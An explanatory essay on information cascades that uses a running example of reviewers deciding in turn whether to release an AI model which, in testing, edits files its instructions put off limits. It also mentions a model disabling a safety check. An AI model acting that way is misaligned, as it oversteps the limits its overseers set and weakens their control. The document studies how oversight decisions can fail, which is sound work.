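# Information Cascades: How a Sequence of Rational Choices Produces Collective Error

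## What an information cascade is

An information cascade occurs when people decide one after another, see what earlier people chose, and eventually do best by following them regardless of their own evidence. Economists introduced the idea in 1992 to explain how sensible people can quickly settle on the same choice, and fairly often on the wrong one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, mentions later applications in law, political science, sociology and zoology.

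Suppose a company is testing a new AI model, and in some tests the model edits files that its instructions put off limits. Five reviewers judge in turn whether this behavior is tolerable in a product. Each studies a different batch of test records, then writes only "approve" or "block" on a shared sheet that later reviewers can read. The fourth reviewer sees three approvals, then finds something worrying in the fourth batch. Whether to block depends on how much evidence the three approvals provide. This is hard to judge because the third reviewer may simply have followed the first two.

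### The terms

The *state* is the unknown fact everyone is trying to judge, here whether the misbehavior is tolerable or intolerable. A *private signal* is evidence that only one reviewer sees, here a batch of records. Signals can mislead, because an unlucky batch can make a harmless habit look alarming or contain no trace of a dangerous one. *Signal accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a private signal points to the true state, and a signal is useful only if p is above one half.

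The *verdict* is the choice to approve or block, which others can see. Economists call it an "action". The *social belief* is the probability that an outsider would assign to the state after reading only the sheet.

The simplest models also assume that all signals are equally accurate and that they are independent once the state is given, so one reviewer's misleading batch does not make anyone else's more likely to mislead. Every reviewer cares only about matching the verdict to the state, and everyone knows that the others reason in the same way. Real review boards depart from all of these assumptions, but the assumptions are useful because they rule out bias, laziness and cowardice as causes of the wrong verdicts that still accumulate in the models.

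### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 7:3 that the behavior is tolerable mean seven chances in ten. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the behavior is tolerable with how probable it is if the behavior is intolerable.

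Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds (1:1) that the behavior is tolerable and gets a reassuring signal that is 70% accurate. Such a signal appears 70% of the time when the behavior is tolerable and 30% of the time when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 7:3. The new odds are 1:1 × 7:3 = 7:3, so the reviewer now believes there is a 70% chance that the behavior is tolerable. For any accuracy p, a reassuring signal multiplies the odds by p:(1 − p).

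A second, independent reassuring signal would bring the odds to 49:9, or about 84%. A worrying signal multiplies the odds by 3:7, which cancels one reassuring signal. When all signals are equally accurate, only the difference between the two counts matters, so six reassuring signals and five worrying ones leave a reviewer with the same odds as one reassuring signal.

Verdicts need more careful interpretation than signals. The first reviewer had only one batch to go on, so an approval reveals a reassuring signal and moves the social belief to 7:3. Later reviewers had also read the sheet, so their approvals may reveal less or nothing.

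### When a reviewer's own evidence stops mattering

Suppose the social belief has reached 49:9 in favor of "tolerable", which takes only two approvals in the simplest model. If the next reviewer's signal is reassuring, the odds rise further and the reviewer approves. If the signal is worrying, the odds fall to 49:9 × 3:7 = 7:3, which still favors "tolerable", so the reviewer still approves.

This reviewer is in an information cascade because their best verdict is the same whatever their private signal is. If the behavior is in fact intolerable, the cascade is called a *wrong cascade*.

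People in a cascade can still learn from their signals, so the common description of them as ignoring those signals can mislead. A worrying batch may lower a reviewer's confidence from 84% to 70%, but it cannot change the verdict. The sheet gains one more "approve", and nobody who reads it can tell whether the batch behind that entry was reassuring or worrying, so the social belief stays at 49:9. The next reviewer faces the same problem and solves it in the same way, as does everyone after that.

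Each of these reviewers decides well for the case at hand but leaves later reviewers no better informed. Economists call this an *information externality*, a harm to people other than the one deciding. A reviewer who blocked on a worrying signal would be more likely to be wrong in that case but would give later reviewers a piece of evidence, which no one in the model is rewarded for doing.

### Herds and conformity

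A *herd* is a run in which everyone from some point on gives the same verdict, so a reader can see it on the sheet. A cascade, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress in their survey, depends on what a reviewer would have done with a different signal, which the sheet does not record.

Herds can occur without cascades. If ten reviewers sit in separate rooms, each with a signal that is 95% accurate, and the behavior is tolerable, all ten will approve about 60% of the time. None of them is in a cascade, since each would have blocked on a worrying signal. The same thing can happen when reviewers see the earlier verdicts. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that in some settings herds must form although cascades may never arise. Every reviewer in such a herd could still draw a signal strong enough to justify dissent, but from some point on nobody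 dissents.

Cascades can also occur without a lasting herd. Suppose that after several uninformative approvals, with the social belief still at 49:9, a specialist whose signals are 90% accurate joins the line. A worrying signal multiplies the odds by 1:9, to 49:81, so the specialist blocks. The reviewers just before the specialist were nonetheless in a cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, pointed out that a better-informed latecomer can break a cascade in this way, and in general a cascade may last for only one person. In the simplest model, where everyone's signals are equally accurate, a cascade never ends once it has begun and always produces a herd, which is probably why people so often use "cascade" and "herd" interchangeably.

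A long row of approvals establishes at most a herd, not a cascade, because the reviewers may each have had good reasons of their own. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited their subjects' beliefs as well as recording their choices so that they could tell the two apart. Researchers can seldom do this outside the laboratory.

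An information cascade differs from conformity. People may conform because they like to fit in, because the group punishes dissenters, because dissent would hurt their reputation, or because agreement itself benefits them, as it does when everyone drives on the same side of the road. A cascade can form without any of these motives. Suppose the fourth reviewer learns that the first three tossed coins. A reviewer who approved to fit in would still have the same reason to approve, but one in a cascade would lose the only reason for disregarding the worrying batch and would block.

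Bikhchandani and colleagues also argued in their 1992 paper that agreement produced by punishment or a taste for conformity tends to become more stable as the crowd grows, while a cascade does not, because later followers add no information. A modest piece of public evidence can overturn a cascade even after many people have joined. They concede that real cases usually mix these causes, so finding social pressure in a group does not rule out a cascade.

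### Seeing evidence and seeing verdicts

Everything so far depends on the shared sheet showing verdicts without the evidence behind them. If each reviewer also attaches the full batch of records, a reviewer may still approve against a worrying signal, but later reviewers can see that signal. The pool of evidence keeps growing, and if the approvals were a mistake, a long enough series of worrying batches will eventually reverse them. With 70% accurate signals, eleven reviewers who pool their evidence reach the right answer about 92% of the time, and twenty-one reach it about 97% of the time. In the simplest model, the accuracy of reviewers who see only verdicts never rises above about 84%, however long the line is.

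*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a whole group chooses the option that nearly all its evidence opposes. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows at the start that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally accurate. Ninety-nine signals favor B, but the person whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that signal, which cancels their own signal for B and leaves the original 51:49 odds in favor of A. So the second person goes to A too, and would have done so with either signal. The third person therefore learns nothing from the second person's choice, is in the same position, and also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to everyone who follows, so all hundred eat at A. If the signals were 70%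 accurate, the pooled evidence would have favored B by odds of roughly 10 to the 36th power to one.

The example deliberately puts the odd signal first, which would happen only one time in a hundred in a random line. But this makes it easy to see that the information was lost when the second person ignored a private signal. If the second person had followed that signal and gone to B, the third would have had two signals for B and one for A, and would have gone to B, as would everyone after that.

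Some verdicts reveal the evidence behind them. Banerjee also describes a case in which each person tries to guess an unknown average as closely as possible. Every guess shifts a little with the guesser's own signal, so later people can work out the signals from the guesses, and the guesses converge on the truth. A verdict of "approve" can hide the reviewer's signal because it covers a wide range of opinion. If the reviewers wrote down probabilities instead, an entry of 70% after a social belief of 84% would immediately reveal the worrying batch.

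The theory concentrates on what people learn from each other's verdicts, even though people can also talk. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) deliberately studied the case where the least information gets through, and they added that choices may be more credible than words. How well the theory fits a given group of reviewers depends a good deal on how much of their evidence they share along with their decisions.

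### The 1992 papers

The theory comes from three papers published in economics and finance journals in 1992, though Banerjee and Welch had both circulated versions by 1989.

Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, tried to explain how initial public offerings behave, in which a company first sells shares to the public. When the shares are sold in sequence, later investors see what earlier ones did and may rationally imitate them regardless of their own information. Offerings then succeed or fail quickly, and a company may set a low price just to avoid the risk that an early refusal will spread. The underwriter, the bank that sells the shares, may prefer investors who cannot easily talk to one another.

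Banerjee started from a wider range of copying, such as how many children people have, which technologies they adopt, and which research topics they take up because they are "hot". He wanted to show that paying attention to others is reasonable for each person but can still be bad for the group. In his model, people may do better on average if some of them have to choose without seeing what anyone else has done. His term "herd behavior" means essentially what the other two papers call a cascade, which is partly why the two terms are confused.

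In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues sought to explain why behavior is often uniform within a group yet can change very suddenly. Unmarried couples who lived together, for instance, caused scandal in the 1950s but attracted hardly any notice by the 1980s. Existing theories of conformity could explain the uniformity, but most of them made it rigid. Cascades offered an explanation for both, because a small amount of new information can upset a consensus that rests on very little.

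Their opening illustration is journal review. A referee who can judge a paper's quality only imperfectly rejects it. A referee at a second journal hears of the rejection and leans toward rejecting the paper too. If the second referee does reject it, a referee at a third journal hears of both rejections. Only rejections can cascade here, since one acceptance ends the process. When every reviewer in a line approves or blocks in turn, a cascade can lead to either wrong approvals or wrong rejections.

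For AI, the question is whether a series of approvals, each defensible given what its reviewer could see, can lead to an approval that nobody with all the evidence would defend. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, raises the related worry that companies may accept a series of small increases in risk that accumulate. A cascade involves a different problem, which is that evidence fails to accumulate from one decision to the next. There is no known direct test for cascades in AI release decisions, so any answer has to be inferred from models of cascades and from what people do in other settings.

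## How two early approvals can settle every later verdict

The simplest version of the theory has two states, two signals and two verdicts, and can be solved by hand. Bikhchandani and colleagues call it the simple binary model in their survey. It keeps the assumptions already described and starts the reviewers at even odds that the behavior is tolerable. If a reviewer's odds come out even, the reviewer follows the private signal.

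### One reviewer at a time

The first verdict always reveals the first reviewer's signal. If it is an approval and p is again 0.7, the second reviewer starts from odds of 7:3. A reassuring signal raises them to 49:9, and the reviewer approves. A worrying signal lowers them to 1:1, and the reviewer breaks the tie by following the signal and blocking. Later reviewers can therefore infer the second reviewer's signal from the verdict too. If the first verdict is a block, the same reasoning applies with the verdicts swapped.

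If the sheet shows one approval and one block, the two signals cancel, the odds are 1:1, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. But if it shows two approvals, the odds are 49:9 and the third reviewer is in the approval cascade described earlier. Two blocks start a blocking cascade in the same way. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) states as a lemma that, from even odds, a cascade begins with the third person if and only if the first two agree.

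The same reasoning applies to every later reviewer. A reviewer needs only the lead from the sheet, meaning the number of approvals minus the number of blocks. A reviewer who saw only a running total would therefore do as well as one who saw every verdict in order, as Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992. If approvals lead by one, a worrying signal produces a tie and the reviewer blocks. If they lead by two, the evidence still favors approving by one signal despite the worrying one, so the reviewer approves anyway.

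Once a cascade begins, the social belief stops changing, because each reviewer would give the same verdict in either state, so the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1:1. With 70% accurate signals, the social belief can only be 16%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 84%, however many people review the behavior.

### How often the line settles on the wrong verdict

Suppose the behavior is intolerable, and take the reviewers in pairs, starting when the lead is zero. With probability (1 − p)², both get falsely reassuring signals and start a wrong approval cascade. With probability p², both get worrying signals and start a correct blocking cascade. With probability 2p(1 − p), they get one of each, the lead returns to zero, and the next pair starts over. At p = 0.7, these probabilities are 9%, 49% and 42%.

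Let W be the probability that the line eventually enters a wrong cascade. That happens either with the current pair or after a split, when the chance is W again:

W = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) × W

Solving for W gives

W = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.7 this is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. The figure is the same if the behavior is tolerable and the mistake is blocking it.

By Bayes' rule, every approval cascade starts at odds of 49:9 that the behavior is tolerable. If those odds are right, 9 of every 58 approval cascades are wrong, which is again 15.5%. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, likewise put the chance of a correct cascade at 0.84 for this accuracy.

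Cascades also start quickly. At p = 0.7, 58% of lines are in a cascade after two verdicts and 97% after eight. On average, only about three and a half reviewers act on their own evidence. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, that average stays below four even when signals are barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The wrong-cascade rate is roughly half the 30% error rate of a reviewer working alone, so people in a cascade are right to defer. But if fifteen reviewers pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 5% of the time. An endless line of reviewers who share only their verdicts does about as well as a majority vote of five who share their evidence, which is wrong 16% of the time.

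| Signal accuracy | Error of one reviewer alone | Wrong cascades in a long line | Error of the majority of 15 pooled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | less than 0.01% |

When signals are weak, a long line of reviewers is barely more accurate than a single reviewer. If each signal is 51% accurate, the line settles on the right verdict 52% of the time, whereas pooling ten thousand such signals would give the right verdict about 98% of the time.

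More accurate signals reduce wrong cascades throughout the table, but not in every model. *Social Learning in Continuous Time* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) studies investors who choose when to act instead of waiting for a fixed turn. In that model, better signals can make wrong cascades more likely if people start without strong opinions.

### What happens in a tie

The figure of 15.5% depends surprisingly heavily on the tie rule. In the 1992 version of the model, a reviewer with even odds tosses a coin. A second reviewer with a worrying signal then approves half the time, so two approvals are weaker evidence than before, yet they still start a cascade. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula for any tie rule. If β is the probability that a tied reviewer follows the private signal, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is

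(1 − p)(1 − βp) / (1 − 2βp(1 − p))

With β = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. At p = 0.7, the line is wrong 24.7% of the time if tied reviewers toss a coin. If they always copied the previous verdict, β would be zero, the first reviewer would determine every later verdict, and the line would be wrong 30% of the time.

Ties can also disappear, as they do when Wu, Poojary and Berry make signals slightly more accurate in one state than in the other. With one accuracy at 0.7 and the other slightly higher, the chance of a correct cascade drops from 0.84 to about 0.75, because opposing signals no longer cancel exactly and a single verdict in one direction is enough to start a cascade. Real evidence seldom balances perfectly, so a 15.5% chance of a wrong cascade is probably near the low end of what such models predict.

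The tie rule also affects how to read a sheet. Suppose again that the fourth reviewer sees three approvals and then finds something worrying in the fourth batch. If tied reviewers follow their own signals, the three approvals amount to two reassuring signals, and the fourth reviewer should approve. If tied reviewers copy, the approvals amount to only one reassuring signal, which the worrying batch cancels, so blocking is as reasonable as approving. Goeree and colleagues point out that, because of this ambiguity, an outsider who cannot see the signals can reconcile any sequence of verdicts with rational behavior.

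### The same evidence in a different order

Suppose that, of the first four batches, two are reassuring and two are worrying. Together, they favor neither verdict. If the reassuring batches come first, the first two reviewers approve, the next two approve despite their worrying signals, and so does everyone after them. If the worrying batches come first, every reviewer blocks. In the other four orders, neither verdict ever leads by two, and the fifth reviewer starts again from even odds.

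Economists call this path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of the evidence as well as its content. Some orders can lead reviewers to a verdict that most of the evidence contradicts. Suppose ten of fifteen batches are reassuring and five are worrying. Pooled, they favor "tolerable" by about 69:1, but if they reach the reviewers in random order, the reviewers settle on blocking about 15% of the time.

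Someone who arranges the reviews could deliberately make an approval cascade more likely by giving the first two reviewers the batches most likely to look harmless. They wouldn't need to hide or alter any records. The trick would fail if later reviewers knew about it, because they would give the early approvals less weight.

Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that everyone after the second person can be worse off if the first is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose the first reviewer's signals are 71% accurate and everyone else's are 70%. One approval then outweighs the second reviewer's worrying signal, so the whole line follows the first reviewer and is wrong 29% of the time. If the first reviewer were only 69% accurate, the second would still act on their own signal, and the line would settle on the wrong verdict only about 20% of the time.

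### What one revealing verdict would be worth

The simple binary model makes it possible to put a size on the information externality.

If the first two reviewers in a line approve, a third who approves whatever the batch contains has a 15.5% chance of being wrong. If the third reviewer instead follows their private signal, and everyone knows it, their own chance of error rises to 30%. But a worrying batch now leads to a block, which cuts the lead to one and lets later reviewers' signals affect the verdict again. If everyone afterward behaves as usual, the chance that the line settles on the wrong verdict falls from 15.5% to about 10%.

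One reviewer gives up 14.5 percentage points of accuracy, and those far enough down the line gain about five points each. The extra information helps only from the fifth reviewer onward, so the fourth gains nothing. In a line of a hundred, the exchange would be well worth making, but a reviewer who cares only about the present case has no reason to make it. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, describes following the herd as selfish though individually rational. "Selfish" is a harsh word, since the reviewer may be doing their best to get this case right.

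*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) analyzes a planner who pays people to go against the herd, but only when the belief implied by earlier choices is already extreme. People with strong contrary evidence then act on it, learning continues efficiently, and the total cost can be as small as the planner likes. In the simple binary model nobody has such strong evidence, so the payment would have to be large. After two approvals, a reviewer with a worrying signal still thinks approval is 70% likely to be right, and would block only for a bonus worth at least 40% of the value of a correct verdict. Asking reviewers for a first judgement before they see the sheet would obtain the same signals without a bonus.

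### When the starting odds and the costs are unequal

Release decisions lack the symmetry of this model. Most odd behaviors found in testing are probably harmless, and approving a dangerous one is usually worse than blocking a harmless one. The following example, an original calculation with invented numbers, accounts for both.

Suppose that, based on experience, the odds that a behavior of this kind is tolerable are 9 to 1. The company approves only at odds of at least 10 to 1, which is the right standard if a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong block. Signals are still 70% accurate.

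| Verdicts so far | Odds before the next signal | Odds after a reassuring signal | Odds after a worrying signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9:1 | 21:1, approve | 3.9:1, block |
| One approval | 21:1 | 49:1, approve | 9:1, block |
| Two approvals | 49:1 | 114:1, approve | 21:1, approve |
| One block | 3.9:1 | 9:1, block | 1.7:1, block |

The first reviewer follows the private signal. If the first verdict is a block, the second reviewer blocks even with a reassuring signal, because the resulting odds of 9:1 fall short of the standard. Every later reviewer blocks for the same reason, which makes a blocking cascade. If the first verdict is an approval, the second reviewer still follows the private signal. A block then returns the odds to their starting value of 9:1, while a second approval raises them to 49:1. After two approvals, a worrying signal lowers the odds only to 21:1, which still meets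 the standard, so the third reviewer and everyone after that approve whatever their own signals. No ties arise, so the tie rule has no effect.

The long-run rates follow from the same kind of equation as before. Suppose the behavior is intolerable, and let A be the chance of lasting approval. The first signal must be misleading, which has probability 0.3. Then either the second signal is misleading too, or it is accurate and the line starts over:

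A = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × A)

This gives A = 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. If the behavior is tolerable, let B be the chance of lasting blocking. Either the first signal is misleading, or an accurate signal and then a misleading one bring the line back to its start:

B = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × B

This gives B = 0.3/0.79, or about 38%.

Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, study a line with the same asymmetry, in which one cascade can start after a single signal but the other needs two. At 75% accuracy they find error rates of 4/13 and 1/13, the same rates these equations give when 0.75 replaces 0.7.

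Their paper also explores whether hard evidence would help. Firms that own the same type of machine decide in turn whether to replace it, and a test can prove the design faulty but not sound. Without the test, firms settle on replacing the machine 31% of the time when the design is sound, and on keeping it 8% of the time when the design is faulty. In one version of the model, each firm may instead pay for a public test and collect a bounty if it proves a fault. Firms then never settle on replacing a sound design, but the chance that they settle on keeping a faulty one rises to about 14%, because a test that misses the fault counts as evidence of soundness. If sound and faulty designs are equally likely, overall accuracy still improves from about 81% to 93%.

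If the reviewers in the release example judged a thousand behaviors, 900 tolerable and 100 intolerable, they would end up approving about 558 of the tolerable ones and 11 of the intolerable ones. They would block the other 342 tolerable and 89 intolerable ones. A single reviewer working alone would wrongly approve 30 and wrongly block 270, so reviewers deciding in sequence make fewer wrong approvals but more wrong blocks. If one wrong approval counts as ten wrong blocks, the weighted error total is about 456 for the sequence, 570 for the single reviewer, and 95 for fifteen reviewers who pool their signals.

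Both kinds of cascade are permanent in the model. In practice, a company with a product waiting has an obvious reason to review a block and much less reason to review an approval, so wrong blocks would probably be easier to correct than these numbers imply.

### What a stricter standard can and cannot do

The strict standard helps a great deal. If the company instead approved anything more likely than not to be tolerable, the first reviewer would approve even with a worrying signal, because the odds that the behavior was tolerable would still be 3.9:1. The line would be in a cascade from the start and would approve all 100 intolerable behaviors.

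The results for other standards, with the same starting odds and signals, are as follows.

| Odds required for approval | Intolerable behaviors approved | Tolerable behaviors blocked | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.9:1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Between 3.9:1 and 9:1 | 38% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Between 9:1 and 21:1 | 11% | 38% | 2% |
| Above 21:1 | 0% | 100% | No approvals |

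Raising the standard lowers the rate of wrong approvals in steps, but the rate can't fall below 2% unless the reviewers approve nothing. If the company requires odds above 21:1, the first reviewer blocks even after a reassuring signal, because that signal raises the odds only to 21:1. Later reviewers learn nothing from that block and do the same, so even a safe behavior is never approved, however many reviewers are added.

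Pooling evidence would remove this limit. Suppose a wrong approval is a hundred times as bad as a wrong block, so the company requires odds of 100:1. Three more reassuring signals than worrying ones would raise the odds to 114:1. If fifteen reviewers pooled their evidence, they could meet this standard for about 87% of tolerable behaviors while approving only about 1.5% of intolerable ones. Reviewers who see only each other's verdicts, and not the evidence behind them, can never meet it. Reviewers can also exceed the limit if they sometimes receive much stronger signals or record finer verdicts than "approve" and "block".

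At the original standard of 10:1, every approval in the cascade is justified. Odds of 49:1 mean a 2% chance that the behavior is intolerable, and the company accepts up to about 9%. But that chance is still 2% after a hundred approvals, the same as after two. If the next ten batches were all worrying, all ten reviewers would still approve, although by the tenth the pooled evidence would put the odds at about 98:1 that the behavior is intolerable.

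Whether a 2% chance of error is acceptable depends on how much harm the behavior could do. The chance hardly matters if a model sometimes formats a table badly, but it may be far too high if the model sometimes disables a safety check, especially if the company makes many such decisions. Among fifty behaviors approved in this way, one on average would be intolerable.

The right standard also depends on who bears the harm. Pastine and Pastine observe that bank panics and market crashes hurt people outside the market, so a public authority may give more weight to a wrong collapse than an individual investor would. With AI releases, a wrong approval is more likely to be the mistake that harms outsiders. If the company's ratio of ten to one leaves out most of the harm to users and the public, its reviewers can apply the standard perfectly and still approve too many releases.

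## When a chain of reviewers keeps learning and when it stops

In the simple binary model, reviewers stop learning from one another as soon as one verdict leads the other by two. They stop so early partly because the model assumes that every reviewer has a signal of the same modest strength, chooses between only two verdicts, gets evidence for free and can't see what happened after earlier decisions. Relaxing these assumptions can let learning continue or end it sooner.

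### Signals with and without a ceiling

Private signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move the odds. With signals that are 70% accurate, the limit is a factor of 7/3. Signals are *unbounded* if, for any factor, however large, a reviewer has some chance of getting a signal that moves the odds by more than that factor, in either direction.

Smith and Sørensen proved that, when there are two states, wrong herds can arise if and only if signals are bounded. With unbounded signals, the social belief approaches certainty about the true state, and from some point on every verdict is right.

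When signals are bounded, learning stops for the same reason as in the binary model. Once the social belief is stronger than the strongest possible signal, no batch can change the next reviewer's verdict.

When signals are unbounded, the social belief cannot settle anywhere short of certainty. Suppose, for example, that it settled at 90% in favor of "tolerable". Some reviewers would still find evidence strong enough to make them block, and they would find it more often if the behavior were intolerable. Each verdict would therefore carry a little information, and an endless series of them would push the belief away from 90%. The reviewers also cannot become certain of something false, because they use Bayes' rule correctly, and beliefs of 99.9% formed that way are wrong only one time in a thousand.

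The difference is easy to calculate with two sets of signals from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. In both, each batch of records produces a score s between 0 and 1, and higher scores are more reassuring. In the bounded version, the probability density of a score is 1/2 + s if the behavior is tolerable and 3/2 − s if it is intolerable, so the likelihood ratio ranges from 1:3 to 3:1. In the unbounded version, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so the ratio is s:(1 − s), which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

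In the unbounded version, a reviewer who faces social odds of r:1 blocks if s is below 1/(1 + r). From the probability of blocking in each state, it follows that each approval in an unbroken run adds exactly 2 to r. With bounded signals, the same calculation shows that each approval changes r to r(7 + 3r)/(1 + 5r).

| Approvals in a row | Odds of "tolerable", bounded signals | Odds of "tolerable", unbounded signals |
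|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 1 | 1.67:1 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 2.14:1 | 5:1 |
| 5 | 2.78:1 | 11:1 |
| 10 | 2.98:1 | 21:1 |
| 100 | just under 3:1 | 201:1 |

With bounded signals, the odds approach 3:1 but never reach it. No reviewer is in a cascade, since each could have drawn a batch worrying enough to justify a block. But such batches become unlikely so quickly that in many lines nobody ever blocks again. Economists call this a *limit cascade*. If the behavior is intolerable, there is about a 15% chance that every reviewer approves it. Including lines that switch verdicts before settling, 25% settle on the wrong one. An outsider reading the sheet could not tell a limit cascade from an ordinary one.

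Signals can also be unbounded in only one direction, which may describe safety testing better than signals that are bounded or unbounded in both. A single record of a model disabling a safety check might be conclusive, while no batch of clean records can rule out such behavior. In theory, some reviewer would then eventually have the evidence to overturn a wrong approval, but a wrong block could last forever.

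### How long "eventually" can be

With unbounded signals, a wrong run is certain to end, but it may take a very long time. In the unbounded example, if the behavior is intolerable, the chance that the first n reviewers all approve it is roughly 1/(πn), or 3% for ten reviewers and 0.3% for a hundred. A wrong run that has lasted n reviewers therefore has about an even chance of lasting n more.

These probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Every line makes only a finite number of mistakes, but the expected number is infinite because a few lines keep making mistakes for a very long time. If the reviewers shared their scores, ten of them would typically reach odds of about 22,000 to 1, compared with 21 to 1 after ten approvals.

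*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* examines how common strong signals must be to avoid this. The answer depends on the probability that a reviewer's own evidence puts the chance of "tolerable" below some small number q. For a broad class of signals, the expected number of mistakes is finite only if this probability shrinks more slowly than q as q approaches zero. In the example it shrinks at exactly the same rate as q, so the expected number of mistakes is infinite. Measurements with bell-curve noise do worse because their extreme values are even rarer.

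The paper also proves that, for this class of signals, a planner cannot solve the problem by choosing which earlier verdicts each person sees. Someone who learns a lot from earlier verdicts relies on them, so their own verdict reveals little, while someone who learns less makes more mistakes. The bonuses for dissent described earlier can work at little cost, but no finite budget could cover all the bonuses the planner must be ready to offer.

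Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that no data could distinguish signals that are extremely rarely decisive from signals that never are. For ten or twenty reviewers, it matters much more whether strong evidence is likely to turn up in the first few batches.

### When a single block outweighs a hundred approvals

When strong signals exist, a reviewer who blocks after a long run of approvals must have found evidence that outweighed the entire run, so anyone who sees the block should lean toward blocking too. In the unbounded example, one block after a hundred approvals moves the odds from 201:1 in favor of "tolerable" to about 2:1 against.

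This affects whether reviewers should see one another's verdicts. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares arrangements by how often the last person in a line decides correctly. In one example, three people each have a signal that is 90% accurate, and anyone whose evidence is tied chooses the lower option, which here means blocking. If everyone sees all earlier verdicts and the first reviewer blocks, the second blocks too, whatever the second batch contains. The third reviewer may then block even though two of the three signals were reassuring. The third reviewer is right 93.6% of the time in this arrangement, and 97.2% if the second reviewer decides without seeing the first verdict.

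The ranking can reverse if some signals are much stronger than others. A block reveals an exceptionally strong signal only if the reviewer had seen the approvals and overruled them, because a reviewer working alone might block on weak evidence. Noguchi and colleagues also study lines in which the first few people decide alone and everyone after them sees all earlier decisions. The best number of people to have decide alone falls as conclusive signals become more common and as ordinary signals become less accurate.

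### Reviewers who draw on the same sources

So far, the reviewers' signals have been independent given the state. Real reviewers may use the same testing software or read the same incident reports, which makes their mistakes similar. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) models this by letting each person's signal repeat the previous person's with a fixed probability and otherwise come from a fresh source.

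A herd always forms in the model. Between no overlap and complete overlap, the chance of a wrong herd repeatedly climbs and then drops suddenly, rather than rising steadily. With complete overlap, everyone in the line repeats the first signal.

The drops occur because people who know that earlier verdicts may share a source need to see more verdicts before they set their own evidence aside. Suppose the starting odds are 2:1 that a behavior is tolerable, signals are 70% accurate, and reviewers approve any behavior that is more likely than not to be tolerable. If sources are independent, two blocks at the start begin a blocking cascade. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of repeating the previous reviewer's source, it takes four blocks, and at 80% it takes nine. But a reassuring signal after a row of blocks keeps its full strength of 7:3, because a signal that differs from the previous one must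 have come from a fresh source.

Overlap therefore weakens the evidence but keeps reviewers acting on it for longer. Awaya and Krishna find cases in which some overlap is better than none. They also point out that a reviewer who dissents after ten identical verdicts may be rational. These results all depend on reviewers knowing how much their sources overlap, which real reviewers could easily misjudge.

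### More than two possible states

"Tolerable or intolerable" is a simplification. The theorem about unbounded signals is harder to apply with three or more states, because signals may provide overwhelming evidence for some states but not for others.

*Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of investors judging whether a share is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. They want to buy if it is undervalued, because the price should recover, or if it is overvalued, because they hope to ride a bubble. Buying is a mistake only if the share is fairly valued. Each investor gets a reading equal to the number of the true state (1, 2 or 3) plus bell-curve noise. A very low or very high reading can make state 1 or state 3 almost certain, but no reading can do the same for state 2. Even a reading of exactly 2 is only 1.65 times as likely under a fair valuation as under either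 alternative. If investors initially consider the two outer states equally likely, and together at least 1.65 times as likely as the middle one, everyone buys whatever their reading, so nobody learns anything from the others' purchases.

Letting investors also sell a small amount solves the problem. Selling a small amount is the best choice when the share is overvalued, so investors with strong evidence of overvaluation now sell, and a long run of buying becomes evidence against overvaluation. Extreme readings can then distinguish the two remaining states. As a result, investors learn the right choice from any starting belief that doesn't rule out any of the states.

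Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* that learning with many states is guaranteed if, for any two choices, signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence that either one is better than the other. Chen's investors learn even though this condition fails, so it is not necessary for learning.

Chen also shows that the starting belief can determine whether a group learns the truth. In another example with three states and two choices, a group that considers the outer states exactly equally likely can herd on the wrong choice, while a group that starts out slightly favoring one of them learns the truth. This cannot happen with two states and a finite number of choices, because if wrong herding is possible from one starting belief that rules out neither state, it is possible from every such belief.

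### A wider range of verdicts

Reviewers who write down probabilities instead of verdicts reveal their private signals, but only if they have a reason to report the exact number. One way to give them a reason is to penalize each report by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 means tolerable and 0 means intolerable. A reviewer then does best by reporting their actual probability. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a general result by the economist Nageeb Ali that people eventually reach the truth, even with bounded signals, if their choices are *responsive*, meaning that they shift with every small change in belief.

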